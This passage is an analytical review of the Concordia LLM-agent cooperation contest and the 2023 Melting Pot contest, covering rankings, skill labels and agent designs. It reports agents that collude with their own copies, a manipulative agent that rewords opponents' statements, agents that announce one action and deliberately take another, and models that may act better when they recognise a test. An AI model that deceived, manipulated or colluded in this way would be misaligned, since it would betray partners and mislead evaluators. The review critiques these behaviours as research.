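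The organisers could reply that their definition deliberately includes ability, because cooperative intelligence is about achieving goals and an agent that cannot recognise a good deal is not much use as a partner. This is a fair defence of the ranking, but it limits what people can conclude from it. A better reasoner might score higher when cooperation benefits it, then use the same skill to cheat when cheating benefits it. Giving every entrant the same language model removed one source of differences in ability, but others remained, since a scaffold that calculates profits also makes an agent better at reasoning.

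Language models are also sensitive to framing, the story around a decision. An agent may support a strike because its training data is sympathetic to strikers, then refuse an equivalent deal between two companies. The organisers varied the stories so that an agent could not rely on one setting. But they also varied the partners and the number of players, which makes it hard to tell what caused a change in behaviour. To isolate framing, they would need to keep the payoffs and partners fixed and change only the story. A capable model might also recognise an artificial story as a test and behave better than it would in real use.

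The organisers' main safeguard was to vary the agents' partners. Smith and colleagues describe background players based on common human behaviour, including naive altruists, stubborn players and conditional cooperators, who cooperate only if others do. Some held-out scenarios also included partners with whom cooperating did not benefit the agent. The organisers told entrants to build agents that could cooperate while avoiding irrational losses.

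The two-village game from the first section shows what this variety can achieve. Suppose two villages play it for ten seasons. An altruist always sends guards, a stubborn partner never does, and a conditional cooperator sends them until the other village fails to. The table shows each strategy's total with each partner, including a copy of itself, as in resident mode.

| Agent's strategy | Altruist | Stubborn partner | Conditional cooperator | Copy of itself | Total |
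|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always send guards | 10 | −10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Never send guards | 20 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 22 |
| Cooperate conditionally | 10 | −1 | 10 | 10 | 29 |

The agent that cooperates conditionally scores highest, and the one that cooperates unconditionally scores lowest. An agent that sent guards only because the story made it sound noble would lose heavily to the stubborn partner. The result depends on the mix of partners. Without the games against copies, the agent that never sends guards would win by 22 to 19, mainly because it exploits the altruist.

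Varied partners therefore make it harder for an agent to succeed through habit or by responding to one kind of story. They do not separate willingness to cooperate from the ability to do so, because working out how to treat each partner also tests reasoning. An even cleverer agent would cooperate with the conditional cooperator and exploit the altruist. An average score across all partners would rank that agent highest, but separate scores for each type of partner would help to reveal the exploitation.

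## What the tournament scores showed

The results cover 26 agents: the 25 final submissions and the rational agent, a ready-made agent that the organisers used as a baseline. The average agent got less than half of the points theoretically available, and most submissions did not clearly beat the baseline. An agent's exact rank depended on how the organisers counted wins and which partners it met.

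### Putting the scores on one scale

Scores from different scenarios were not directly comparable, because a merchant might finish with 2 coins and a worker with 28. Smith and colleagues therefore rescaled each score using the lowest and highest scores that were theoretically possible in that scenario:

rescaled score = (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

In the invented strike from earlier, a worker can earn between 16 and 32 coins. Earning 28 coins gives a rescaled score of (28 − 16) / (32 − 16) = 0.75.

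On this scale, the mean score was 0.426, with a standard error of 0.005. Smith and colleagues conclude that there is a lot of room for improvement. They are probably right, but it is hard to say how much, because the players usually can't all score 1. If all five workers strike, each scores 0.75, since only someone who goes to work during a successful strike can earn the maximum. In the apple trade, the buyer and seller can gain 3 coins between them. If the scale runs from 0 to 3 coins, two excellent hagglers who split the gains equally score 0.5 each. So we can't infer from a mean of 0.426 that the agents found 43% of the possible mutual gains.

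Mean scores varied a lot between scenarios. Most were fairly low, but several were above 0.5 and one was close to 0.9. The published standard error doesn't reflect this variation, and is small mainly because the organisers ran many games. If the scenario means had a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, drawing a different 14 scenarios from the same pool would typically shift the overall mean by about 0.2/√14, or 0.05, which is ten times the published standard error.

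### Which scenarios were hard

The organisers labelled the substrates with the skills they expected agents to need, such as persuasion or calculation. They did this before seeing any submissions, so the results could not influence the labels. Smith and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate each label's effect on scores. The labels for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

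Smith and colleagues see this as a sign that the contest tested what it was meant to, since agents did worse in scenarios that demanded more cooperative skill. But the scale could produce part of the effect, because negotiation scores may be low only because two bargainers cannot both get the maximum. The estimated effect of persuasion is also hard to interpret, since Haggling is the only one of the five substrates without the persuasion label and differs from the others in other ways too.

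The organisers also estimated each agent's abilities from its scores under different labels. Persuasion was the main ability that set the top agents apart from the baseline, while the lowest scorers were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. These profiles are best treated as leads for further study, because the organisers used only labels associated with lower scores and published profiles only for agents whose results the model predicted reasonably well. For some agents, the model's predictions were worse than guessing the agent's average score every time.

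### How the Elo ranking worked

The organisers based their main ranking on Elo ratings, a system designed for chess. The ratings r of two agents, A and B, give the chance that A beats B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400))

Only the gap between the ratings matters. The first-round leader, in2ai_megamind, had a rating of 1588, and the baseline had 1477. The gap of 111 points gives:

1 / (1 + 10^(−111/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.53) ≈ 0.65

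The leader should therefore beat the baseline about 65% of the time. In this round, agents played alongside the organisers' background players, not each other, so beating another agent presumably meant scoring higher in the same scenario.

Elo ratings change after each comparison. The winner takes points from the loser, and it takes more if the win was unexpected. The number of points is K × (1 − the winner's predicted chance), where K is a constant, usually 16 or 32. If K is 32, in2ai_megamind gains 11 points when it beats the baseline and loses 21 when the baseline wins. If it wins the predicted 65% of the time, its rating stays about the same.

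Before the contest, the Cooperative AI Foundation had said it would rank submissions by average returns, without mentioning Elo. Smith and colleagues explain that raw scores were hard to compare because the substrates had randomised settings. But Elo ignores margins, so a win by one coin counts as much as a win by twenty. This probably made little difference in the first round, because the Elo order closely matched the order by average rescaled score.

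The ratings were close together. The sixth-placed agent was only 30 points behind the leader, so the leader should have beaten it 54% of the time. Even against the lowest-rated agent, J7_se7en (1412), the leader's predicted chance of winning was 73%.

### Fifteen better than the baseline, or five?

The Cooperative AI Foundation announced that 15 submissions had beaten its highest baseline. This matches the Elo ranking, in which the baseline came 16th out of 26. But Smith and colleagues found that only five agents were significantly better than the baseline.

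Both figures are correct, because even the smallest lead places one agent above another in a ranking. The agent in 15th place, Just_In_Time, had a rating of 1480, three points more than the baseline. That lead gives it a 50.4% chance of beating the baseline.

The count of five significantly better agents comes from a regression that compares each agent's rescaled scores with the baseline's and accounts for some scenarios being harder for everyone. For each agent, the regression gives a range that should contain the true difference with 95% probability. An agent counts as significantly better only if the whole range is above zero. Most of the other agents were either not clearly different from the baseline or significantly worse.

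Fifteen agents finished ahead of the baseline, but by itself that is weak evidence that the entrants improved on it. If luck alone had decided the order of the 26 agents, the baseline would have been equally likely to finish in any place, and at least 15 agents would have finished ahead of it 42% of the time (11 of the 26 possible places).

The figure of five is more convincing. If none of the 25 agents really differed from the baseline, a test like this would wrongly identify fewer than one as better, on average. However, all the comparisons used the same baseline, so if it scored low by chance, every agent would have looked better than it was.

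So most teams had about two months to work on their agents and still ended up with nothing clearly better than a ready-made one.

### Counting the same results in other ways

Elo gives each agent a single number, which works badly when agent A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard example of rock, paper, scissors. Elo rates all three moves equally and predicts even odds for every match, although each result is certain.

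Near-copies of an agent can also distort Elo ratings. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. Lanctot and colleagues calculate that if ten copies of B take part, Elo estimates A's chance of beating C at only 63%, because most of the evidence now comes from close matches against B. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rating method that copies do not affect. The problem could well have arisen in Concordia, where every agent ran on the same model, the organisers gave everyone the same starter notebook, and two entries had "loss_aversion" in their names.

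Smith and colleagues checked the Elo ranking by ranking the agents again with three voting methods that Lanctot and colleagues had adapted for AI agents. These methods treat each test as a voter who ranks the agents from best to worst.

- **Copeland** gives an agent one point for every rival it beats in a majority of comparisons, and half a point for every tie.
- **Ranked Pairs** goes through the head-to-head results from the most to the least decisive, accepts each one unless it would complete a circle with those already accepted, and reads the ranking off the accepted results.
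- **Iterative Maximal Lotteries** looks for the agent, or the weighted mix of agents, that no rival would beat on average, puts it at the top, removes it and repeats the process with the rest.

A small example from Lanctot and colleagues shows how these methods can disagree with Elo. Three athletes, A, B and C, compete in five events. A finishes ahead of B in four events, and C finishes ahead of A in three and ahead of B in three. A and C each win six of their ten pairwise comparisons, so Elo rates them equally. All three voting methods put C first because C finishes ahead of each of the others in most events.

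The table shows the first-round places of the baseline and the top eight agents by Elo. Some names are shortened, and an equals sign marks a tie.

| Agent | Elo | Iterative Maximal Lotteries | Copeland | Ranked Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1 (1588) | 1 | 1 | 1= |
| fluffyagent_v16 | 2 (1577) | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| super_agent | 3 (1566) | 2 | 6 | 1= |
| taehun_cgcal | 4 (1564) | 4 | 2= | 8 |
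| hgyun_loss_aversion | 5 (1562) | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| larg_best_option | 6 (1558) | 7 | 7= | 4 |
| xaurish_v2v | 7 (1553) | 3 | 2= | 6= |
| code_agent | 8 (1539) | 8 | 7= | 15 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 16 (1477) | 15= | 14= | 14 |

Only in2ai_megamind keeps the same rank under all four methods, counting a tie for first. In the first round, the top three agents vary by method, although Smith and colleagues write that the same three were strongest under every method. For example, super_agent ranks sixth under Copeland, and fluffyagent_v16 ranks fifth under Iterative Maximal Lotteries.

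Across the four ranking methods, broad groups are much more stable than exact places. Seven agents are in the top eight under all four. The same six agents are at the bottom under Elo, Copeland and Iterative Maximal Lotteries, though their order differs. The baseline stays near the middle, with 13 to 15 submissions ahead of it.

Iterative Maximal Lotteries also helps explain why the places just below the top are so unstable. Under this method, a whole-number score means an agent beat everyone still in the running, and fractions mean several agents share a level. The leader scored 18.00, and the next three, super_agent, xaurish_v2v and taehun_cgcal, scored 17.43, 17.31 and 17.25. These three seem to have beaten each other in a circle, so no order of them fits all the results. Gemp, Diaz and colleagues propose a method for such cases that looks for the order that mispredicts the fewest comparisons.

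The Ranked Pairs result conflicts with the Copeland result. In2ai_megamind got 25 points under Copeland, which means it beat all 25 rivals head to head. Ranked Pairs should always put such an agent alone in first place, but the published table shows it tied with super_agent. Either the two calculations used different comparisons or one of them contains an error.

Smith and colleagues also tried an experimental method that treats every run of a game as a separate election, without first averaging the runs. The method ranked fluffyagent_v16 first, in2ai_megamind joint second and taehun_cgcal only 13th. They call fluffyagent_v16 the sole winner, but it scored 9.33 and the next four agents scored between 9.11 and 9.22. Such scores would usually be read to mean that all five share the top level.

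### The reversal in the final round

The best agents then played one another in a final cross-play round, which decided the prizes. Smith and colleagues refer to five finalists in some places and six in others. Their tables list the top five submissions by Elo, with the baseline as a sixth player, and omit larg_best_option, the submission that had come sixth.

| Agent | First-round Elo | Cross-play Elo | Cross-play place under all three voting methods |
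|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 1561 | 1 |
| fluffyagent_v16 | 1577 | 1538 | 2 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion | 1562 | 1533 | 3 |
| super_agent | 1566 | 1476 | 5 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 | 6 |
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 | 1433 | 4 |

Ranking the agents by Elo moved in2ai_megamind from first place to last, below the baseline, and taehun_cgcal from fourth to first. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave first prize to taehun_cgcal, second to fluffyagent_v16 and third to hgyun_loss_aversion, and gave honourable mentions to super_agent and in2ai_megamind.

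The agent taehun_cgcal could move up three places while its rating dropped by three points because Elo ratings are relative to the other players. The average rating was 1500 in both rounds, but the weaker agents didn't reach the second, so an average finalist had to be much better than an average entrant. The six players in the final had averaged 1556 in the first round. If only the opposition had changed, each of them would have dropped by about 56 points. Compared with that expected drop, taehun_cgcal did 53 points better, the baseline did 38 points better, and in2ai_megamind did 99 points worse.

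In Smith and colleagues' tables, the eventual winner placed fourth in the first round under Elo and Iterative Maximal Lotteries, and joint second under Copeland. It was outside the top five only under Ranked Pairs and the experimental method. These rankings contradict their remark that it was never among the top five in that round.

How far in2ai_megamind fell depends on the method. All three voting methods place it fourth and the baseline last. Under Copeland, it beat super_agent and the baseline head to head, and the baseline beat nobody. The Ranked Pairs scores suggest that in2ai_megamind's two wins were narrow. Lanctot and colleagues define an agent's Ranked Pairs score as the sum of the winning margins among that agent and everyone below it. In2ai_megamind scored 15 and super_agent 11, so in2ai_megamind's margins over super_agent and the baseline totaled only 4 comparisons. Super_agent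 beat the baseline by 11. In2ai_megamind could therefore narrowly beat both and still have a low Elo rating if it lost heavily to the top three, because Elo accounts for how often an agent loses to each opponent.

A test on another game gives some reason to prefer Copeland here. Lanctot and colleagues compared several methods on 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and betray each other. Copeland rankings predicted the results of further games better than Elo did. This may not hold for Concordia, and another voting method did worse than Elo in the same test. Still, only Elo supports the claim that the first-round leader ended up worse than the baseline. The order of the top three is better supported, because all four methods agree on it.

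Smith and colleagues also point out that taehun_cgcal leads the combined Elo ranking for both rounds, with 1546 points to in2ai_megamind's 1475. This adds little support, since the combined ranking includes the same cross-play games.

One plausible explanation for the reversal is that agents dealt with characters written by the organisers in the first round, but with other entrants' agents in the final. In2ai_megamind chose among several personalities to counter its opponents, whereas taehun_cgcal looked for common ground while taking its own profit into account. An approach that works on stubborn or naive characters may fail against more capable agents, but nobody has tested whether this explains the reversal.

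The other explanation is luck. Only 26 points separated the top five in the first round, so their order was close to random, and an agent that comes first in such a tight field has probably had some luck that won't last. This could easily explain taehun_cgcal's rise from fourth to first. In2ai_megamind's fall is large for luck alone, but it is hard to tell because the published ratings have no margins of error. The organisers could check by running the final many more times with the agents they have released.

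The contest was meant to find agents that cooperate well with strangers. If the change of partners caused this result, it matters for more than the prizes, because the best agent with one set of strangers was mediocre with another.

### Fourteen scenarios, one model and no human players

Smith and colleagues warn that the 14 held-out scenarios cover only a small part of the situations in which agents might need to cooperate. Every agent ran on Gemma 2 9B, so the scores also cannot show whether the winning scaffold would beat the baseline on a stronger model.

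Some agents may have scored much lower in the evaluation than in development because they overfit to the public scenarios or because their partners in the evaluation were less cooperative. Entrants made 878 submission attempts over the whole contest, which gave them plenty of opportunity to overfit.

The organisers could separate the two causes by running the baseline and the 25 submissions on both sets of scenarios. If the baseline's score dropped as much as the submissions' scores, the held-out scenarios were probably just harder. If the submissions' scores dropped much further, the entrants had probably fitted their agents too closely to the public scenarios. This test would work only if the organisers had not tuned the baseline on the public scenarios.

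Smith and colleagues state in the contest report that no people took part in the evaluation, so nobody knows what a group of ordinary people would have scored in the same situations. The agents would be close to human level if people averaged 0.5, but far behind if people averaged 0.8.

A comparison with humans would need to include scores for each scenario as well as an overall ranking. When Lanctot and colleagues added human results to a ranking of programs that play 54 Atari games, the human came first of ten under a method that counts only first places, and seventh under Copeland's method. The human had the best score in more games than any program, but most of the programs each outscored the human in more than half of the games.

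## What agent designs, logs and the participant survey add

The rankings show which agents did better, but not why. To look for reasons, Smith and colleagues compared the scores with skill labels they had fixed before the contest, used a language model to analyze the agents' code and game logs, and surveyed the teams.

### The skill labels

The organisers gave each substrate between two and four of the following labels.

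| Label | What the agent has to do | Substrates |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Convince others with reasons | All except Haggling |
| Negotiation | Get the best outcome it can by talking | Haggling, State Formation |
| Calculation | Work out payoffs in numbers | Haggling, Labor Collective Action, Reality Show |
| Discouraging antisocial behaviour | Notice and punish uncooperative acts | Labor Collective Action, Reality Show |
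| Convention following | Adopt the group's norms | Reality Show |
| Coordination | Fit its choices to those of others | Pub Coordination |
| Hidden information | Decide without knowing what others know | Pub Coordination |
| Social networks | Take account of who is connected to whom | Pub Coordination |

The finding that five of these labels, including persuasion and negotiation, each lowered scores by 10 to 20 percentage points comes from a regression, which looks for the set of effects that best fits all the scores at once. In simplified form, the model is:

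log(μ / (1 − μ)) = a + (b₁ + u₁)x₁ + … + (b₈ + u₈)x₈

Here μ is the agent's predicted score, and a sets the prediction for a situation without labels. Each x is 1 if the situation has that label and 0 otherwise. The term b is the label's effect on the average agent, and u is how much that effect differs for this agent. The logarithm keeps predicted scores between 0 and 1. If b is −0.6, for example, adding the label lowers a predicted score of 0.50 to about 0.35.

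There are eight label effects to estimate but only five substrates. Coordination, hidden information and social networks appear only in Pub Coordination, so the scores can show their combined effect, but how it is split among the three depends on the model's assumptions. Reality Show has the same labels as Labor Collective Action plus convention following, so the estimated effect of convention following is essentially the difference in scores between those two substrates. Anything else that makes Reality Show harder, such as having three different games to understand, would be mistaken for difficulty with conventions. More versions of the same five stories would not fix this, so the organisers would need new substrates that combine the labels differently.

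Smith and colleagues also say that some agents had moderate success in negotiation tasks. This seems to conflict with the negotiation penalty, but both can be true. Suppose a situation without labels has a predicted score of 0.65, and each of the five harmful labels lowers it by 0.15. Haggling has only one of the five, negotiation, so the average agent would score 0.50 there and a good haggler would score higher. State Formation requires persuasion as well as negotiation, so the average there would be 0.35. In that case, the agents were moderately successful at haggling over fruit, not at negotiation in general.

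### Inferring abilities from scores

To estimate each agent's abilities, the organisers used "measurement layouts", a method from *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023). The paper gives the example of an agent that has to fetch a reward hidden behind one of three walls. The agent needs to understand that the reward still exists, remember which wall it is behind and find a way there. A single failure doesn't show which of these abilities the agent lacks. But if it passes other tests with difficult routes and a lot to remember, it probably does not understand that hidden things still exist. A measurement layout makes this kind of inference using probabilities. Researchers write down what each task demands and how demands and abilities combine to produce a result, and a program infers the likely abilities from the results.

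The method judges each agent on its own results, without comparing it with a population, and Burden and colleagues say it therefore needs many varied tasks. They used 69 tasks to estimate two abilities, navigation and vision, in entrants to the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest for agents that search a 3D arena. Those tasks had measurable demands, such as the distance to the reward. Concordia had 14 held-out scenarios, and each label was either present or absent. So even a sound profile could suggest that one agent was more persuasive than another, but not how resistant an audience it could persuade.

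The organisers fitted the profiles to part of the data and tested them on the rest. The published profiles account for at least 35% of the variation in an agent's test scores. XGBoost, a general-purpose method that adds together many small decision trees, predicted the scores better, which suggests that the profiles miss some patterns in the scores. XGBoost can detect combined effects, such as a label that matters only in resident mode, but it does not produce a list of abilities.

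All the prediction methods used the substrate and the mode as inputs, along with the skill labels. Their success shows that some situations were consistently harder than others, but it doesn't show that the skill labels explain why. Comparing these methods with a model that used only the substrate and the mode would test whether the skill labels improve the predictions.

An agent that seems persuasive may just be better at reasoning. The essay *why another round of prisoner’s dilemma is unlikely to be helpful* points out that results from simpler games are easier to interpret but harder to apply to real life.

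### What the entrants built

Taehun Cha, a PhD candidate at Korea University, won the contest. According to the announcement *Taehun Cha Wins the First Place from Concordia Contest @ Neurips 2024*, his agent weighed its expected reward and the common ground between the agents before acting. In the pub scenario, it might notice that two friends both want live music and suggest a pub it also likes that has a band. This approach is close to the contest's definition of cooperative intelligence.

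The runner-up, fluffyagent_v16, first built a structured picture of the world and the other agents from its limited observations. It then reasoned about that picture using a prompt that drew on game theory and cast the language model as a trusted adviser. Finally, it combined everything into one text and chose an action.

The third-place agent was based on loss aversion, the finding from behavioural economics that people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. It gave each possible action a loss score from 0 to 10 and chose the one with the lowest expected loss. Two other agents in the first-round top six were also cautious: super_agent used a fixed risk-averse strategy, and larg_best_option_agent looked for the action that reduced or avoided risk. Caution may have helped because some partners in the held-out scenarios did not cooperate. But another entry with "loss_aversion" in its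 name came 18th, so loss aversion was not enough by itself to secure a high rank.

in2ai_megamind had several "expert" personalities because its designers thought no single strategy fits every situation. It chose among them using the history of the game, so if it misjudged an opponent, it would choose the wrong one. Such mistakes could have contributed to its fall in the final round.

The entrants' own descriptions of their agents are not good evidence about what worked. The team behind suCCess reported better perception of others and more cooperation in its experiments, yet the agent came 22nd out of 26. Both super_agent and synthetic_tom reasoned about what other agents believed and wanted, but super_agent came third in the first round and synthetic_tom came tenth. J7_se7en asked itself layers of questions about emotions, social standing, group dynamics and risk, and came last. So many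 questions may have confused a small model, or the agent may have had an ordinary bug. Researchers could find out by removing one component at a time from the released agents and rerunning the scenarios.

### Copies and manipulation

Secret AIgent and Sherlock looked for their own copies, and entrants in the 2023 Melting Pot contest had already used in-group tactics. A reasonable argument for this is that an agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma does better by cooperating if it knows its partner will reason exactly as it does, because it can expect the partner to make the same choice. But the contest was supposed to measure cooperation with strangers, and a secret handshake between copies can earn points in resident mode without making the agent better at dealing with anyone else. In real use, it could also help one company's agents collude against customers. If the organisers published visitor scores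 separately, readers could see which agents did well only among their own copies.

Recognising a copy does not guarantee cooperation either. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had pairs of language models play a 20-round game. In each round, a model received 10 points and decided how many to put into a shared pot, which grew by 60% before the two players split it equally. Some models were told that they were playing "another AI agent" and others, falsely, that they were playing themselves. When both players had instructions to put collective welfare first, all four models gave less when told they were playing themselves. GPT-4o gave 2.3 points less per round on average. With selfish instructions, some models gave more when told this. When Long and Teplica reworded the instructions and stopped asking for reasons, the largest average difference shrank from 4.2 points to 1.3.

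The manipulative peace_agent is a clearer problem for a cooperation contest. It repeated its opponents' stated actions back to them in altered form, to exploit how language models rely on the text they are given. The organisers define the persuasion label as making compelling arguments "while maintaining cooperative intent", but an agent's returns do not reveal its intent. The published rankings list no agent under that name, so it is unclear how well the tactic worked.

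### What a language model found in the logs

The organisers used a language model to summarise the strategy in an agent's code and check whether the agent's actions in the game logs fitted that strategy. The model also described the agent's negotiating style in a few sentences and rated ten traits, including fairness, empathy and aggressiveness, from 1 to 5.

Smith and colleagues conclude from this material that agents often got distracted from the task, made selfish decisions or lost track of their goals. They think the underlying language model was often the cause. They also found agents whose behaviour did not match their intended strategy. Entrants similarly reported in the survey that their agents frequently said one thing and then did another.

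A language model can help with this work because it can read far more logs than a person and point out passages worth checking. It can also sort failures fairly accurately if researchers test it against people. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had three people label each of 200 failed debates between language-model agents. The automatic labels scored 0.91 against the agreed human labels for broad types of failure and 0.84 for specific ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Smith and colleagues report no such check and describe their judge only as "an LLM".

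One published summary shows why it matters to check the judge's assessments. An agent playing Ivy Mossheart, who was buying fruit to resell, told the seller that the fruit was beautiful and would sell quickly. This was unlikely to lower the price, and Ivy left without a deal. The judge still praised Ivy's "strong interpersonal skills and cooperative intent". It seems to have rewarded politeness, even though Ivy missed the mutual gain that the contest was about.

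Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) warn about this kind of error in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*. A judge that gives the same answer each time is reliable, but it is valid only if it measures what it is supposed to measure. They cite evidence that language models often substitute their own interpretations for the given criteria and mix up separate qualities, such as fluency and relevance. If the Concordia judge mixed up fairness and empathy, its ten ratings would provide much less information than ten independent ratings.

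Repeating the ratings would not reveal such errors. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language-model judges, mostly by asking them which of two answers was better. Two of the judges were extremely consistent when they repeated the test but strongly favoured answers in a particular position. Simple agreement with people can also be misleading. Suppose a judge and a human each decide that 80% of agents followed their strategies. They would agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The standard correction, Cohen's kappa, measures how much of the remaining gap they close:

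κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If they agree 84% of the time, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5.

Even accurate labels would not show that the mistakes in the logs caused the low scores. Pitre and colleagues examined 500 debates that reached the right answer and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, which differed mainly in whether the agents recovered from their mistakes. Concordia's organisers would likewise need to compare how often strong and weak agents lost track of their goals and how often they recovered.

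### When words and actions differ

Gemma 2's small size probably explains some of the broken promises, but much stronger models also announce one action and take another. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced an action and then acted. In one game, the group splits a restaurant bill equally, so each diner is tempted to order an expensive meal. GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7% of their announcements in this game, but 15.3% in a game where everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort anyone made. Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% to 61.9%, depending on the game. In the games with the most broken announcements, agents had already described the deviation in their private plans more than 90% of the time.

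An agent that doesn't do what it announced may still be cooperating. In the restaurant game, agents running on Llama 4 Maverick usually announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which left the whole group better off. Agents can also misunderstand the game. In one exchange in *From Apology to Action* (2026), a Claude agent described mutual defection as cooperation.

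Agents often do not mention that they are breaking a promise. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose what nine models would announce, and the models departed from these announcements in 56.6% of one-round games. Most of the models' written reasoning showed little or no awareness of the broken promise. This result is weaker evidence about honesty, since an agent may not treat a promise that someone else made for it as binding.

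In Concordia, agents' private plans would help to distinguish betrayal from confusion. A worker that promised to strike while planning to go to work was probably being deceptive. One that planned to strike but went to work anyway more likely changed its mind or lost track. Written plans do not necessarily reflect how a model reaches its decision, but they would still be better evidence than a judge's impression of the agent's character.

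### What the participants reported

Of the 25 teams with final submissions, 20 answered a survey after the contest. Fourteen felt that a lack of computing power had held them back, for example by limiting how much they could test, and six said they had enough. Teams could make only one official submission a day, so those that wanted faster feedback had to recreate the evaluation on their own computers, which some found difficult.

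Teams also reported bugs in the tutorial, incomplete logs and a leaderboard that did not always update properly. The mid-contest change of evaluation model added to these problems. The low final scores may therefore be partly due to teams' working conditions, and teams might have built better agents, even with Gemma 2, if they had had better tools and more computing power.

Most teams tested ideas with small experiments and studied their agents' logs. They also watched the public leaderboard, guessed the leaders' methods from their agents' names and adjusted their own designs. A few teams chose obscure names to make such guessing harder. Copying can spread good ideas, but it also means that the 25 entries were not all independent.

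Smith and colleagues also compared teams' ratings of their own skills with their final ranks. Since first place is rank 1, a negative correlation means that teams that rated their skills higher tended to place better. They do not report how many answers each correlation is based on, so the last column shows the standard 95% range assuming all 20 teams answered.

| Self-rated skill | Correlation with rank | 95% range for 20 teams |
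|---|---|---|
| Open-source codebases | −0.95 | −0.98 to −0.88 |
| Programming | −0.81 | −0.92 to −0.57 |
| Academic research | −0.32 | −0.67 to 0.14 |
| Machine learning | −0.10 | −0.52 to 0.36 |
| Game theory | 0.20 | −0.27 to 0.59 |
| Working with language models | 0.48 | 0.05 to 0.76 |

The uncertainty ranges for academic research, machine learning and game theory all include zero, so the survey cannot show whether these skills helped or hurt. Experience with language models was correlated with worse results, but the range for that correlation almost reaches zero, and one such result among six correlations could easily be due to chance.

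The correlation of −0.95 is suspiciously strong. It would mean that teams' ratings of their own open-source skills accounted for 90% of the variation in rank (0.95² ≈ 0.90), even though many agents scored so closely that their order was partly random. The calculation may have used the average rank at each skill level, which would hide differences between individual teams. With only five averages, the 95% confidence interval would run from almost −1 to −0.42. If teams already knew their results, this may also have influenced how they rated their skills. Coding skill still plausibly helped, because entrants had to work with unfamiliar software that kept changing.

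Teams that had tried other core ideas before settling on one had an average rank of 10.4, compared with 22.0 for those that had not. But the second group contained only about five of the 20 teams, if the 20 were typical of all entrants. Those teams may also have joined late or had less time, which would explain both why they didn't try other ideas and why they ranked poorly.

Teams that spent 11–50% of their time on debugging did better than those that spent less than 11% or more than 75%. Smith and colleagues suggest there is an optimal balance, but cause and effect could run the other way, since a team with a badly broken agent has to spend most of its time fixing it.

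## The 2023 Melting Pot contest: high scores without cooperation

A year before Concordia, many of the same organisers ran the Melting Pot contest, where they also expected that agents would have to cooperate to earn high returns. The winning entry was a set of hand-written programs that could recognise their own copies, and in one of the four games they attacked all other agents.

### Trained agents in pixel worlds

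Each agent in Melting Pot sees a small image of its surroundings in a two-dimensional world and chooses actions such as stepping forward, turning or firing a beam. Agents do not use language, so they can signal to each other only through what they do in the game. The organisers expected entrants to use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to repeat actions that earn rewards, but the rules allowed any method.

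The contest used four substrates.

| Substrate | Players | How players earn rewards | How they can cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 7 | Eating apples | Apples stop growing unless someone leaves the orchard to clean a river |
| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | Eating berries, with some players preferring red and others green | Berries ripen faster if most of the field is one colour |
| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix | 8 | Collecting tokens for cooperation or defection, then confronting another player | Two cooperators earn more than two defectors |
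| Territory: Rooms | 9 | Painting walls in their own colour | Players who stay in their own rooms avoid fights that destroy walls |

Each team submitted a separate population of agents for each substrate, whereas a Concordia entrant wrote one agent for all five situations. The organisers trained the background players, often by teaching a bot several simple behaviours and writing a short script to switch between them. For example, one Clean Up bot cleaned the river only while others were cleaning it.

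For the final evaluation, each team chose up to three of its earlier submissions, and the best one counted. The organisers tested the submissions on 51 held-out scenarios, playing 80 episodes (complete games) per submission, but eight weaker submissions got only 20, according to *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025).

According to Trivedi and colleagues, teams had already spent ten days getting scores on 12 of the 51 held-out scenarios and adjusting their agents in response. They could not see the scenarios, but they could tell which changes raised their scores on almost a quarter of the final test.

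### Eight teams above the baseline

The contest page on AIcrowd, the platform that hosted the competition, explains the scoring. In each scenario, the organisers took the average return of the team's own agents and rescaled it using the baseline agents from the earlier Melting Pot research:

score = (return − worst baseline) / (best baseline − worst baseline)

A score of 1 matches the best baseline, and a better agent can score higher. The organisers averaged the scores within each substrate and then across all four.

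Of the 23 teams in the final evaluation, eight scored above 1. Trivedi and colleagues see this as progress, and some of the eight did use reinforcement learning. But the baselines were fairly easy to beat, since Agapiou and colleagues said they had not tuned them carefully or tried to get the best possible results.

A team called Marlshmallows won first place with hand-written programs. The team wrote a different program for each substrate, watched how it performed and corrected its weaknesses. Trivedi and colleagues think this worked well because the rules of the games were easy to understand. They think trained agents might have won if the rules had been more complicated.

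In Clean Up, the winner's agents lined up along a wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners, and the others went to eat apples. This was real cooperation, because the cleaners gave up apples so that the group could have more, but the agents were copies of one program following a plan set in advance.

In Territory, the agents began by turning and firing their paint beams in a fixed sequence. A neighbour that did not do the same had to be a stranger. From step 70, the agents broke through walls to take territory that was unclaimed or belonged to strangers. They also tracked when a stranger had last fired, so that they could attack before it could fire again.

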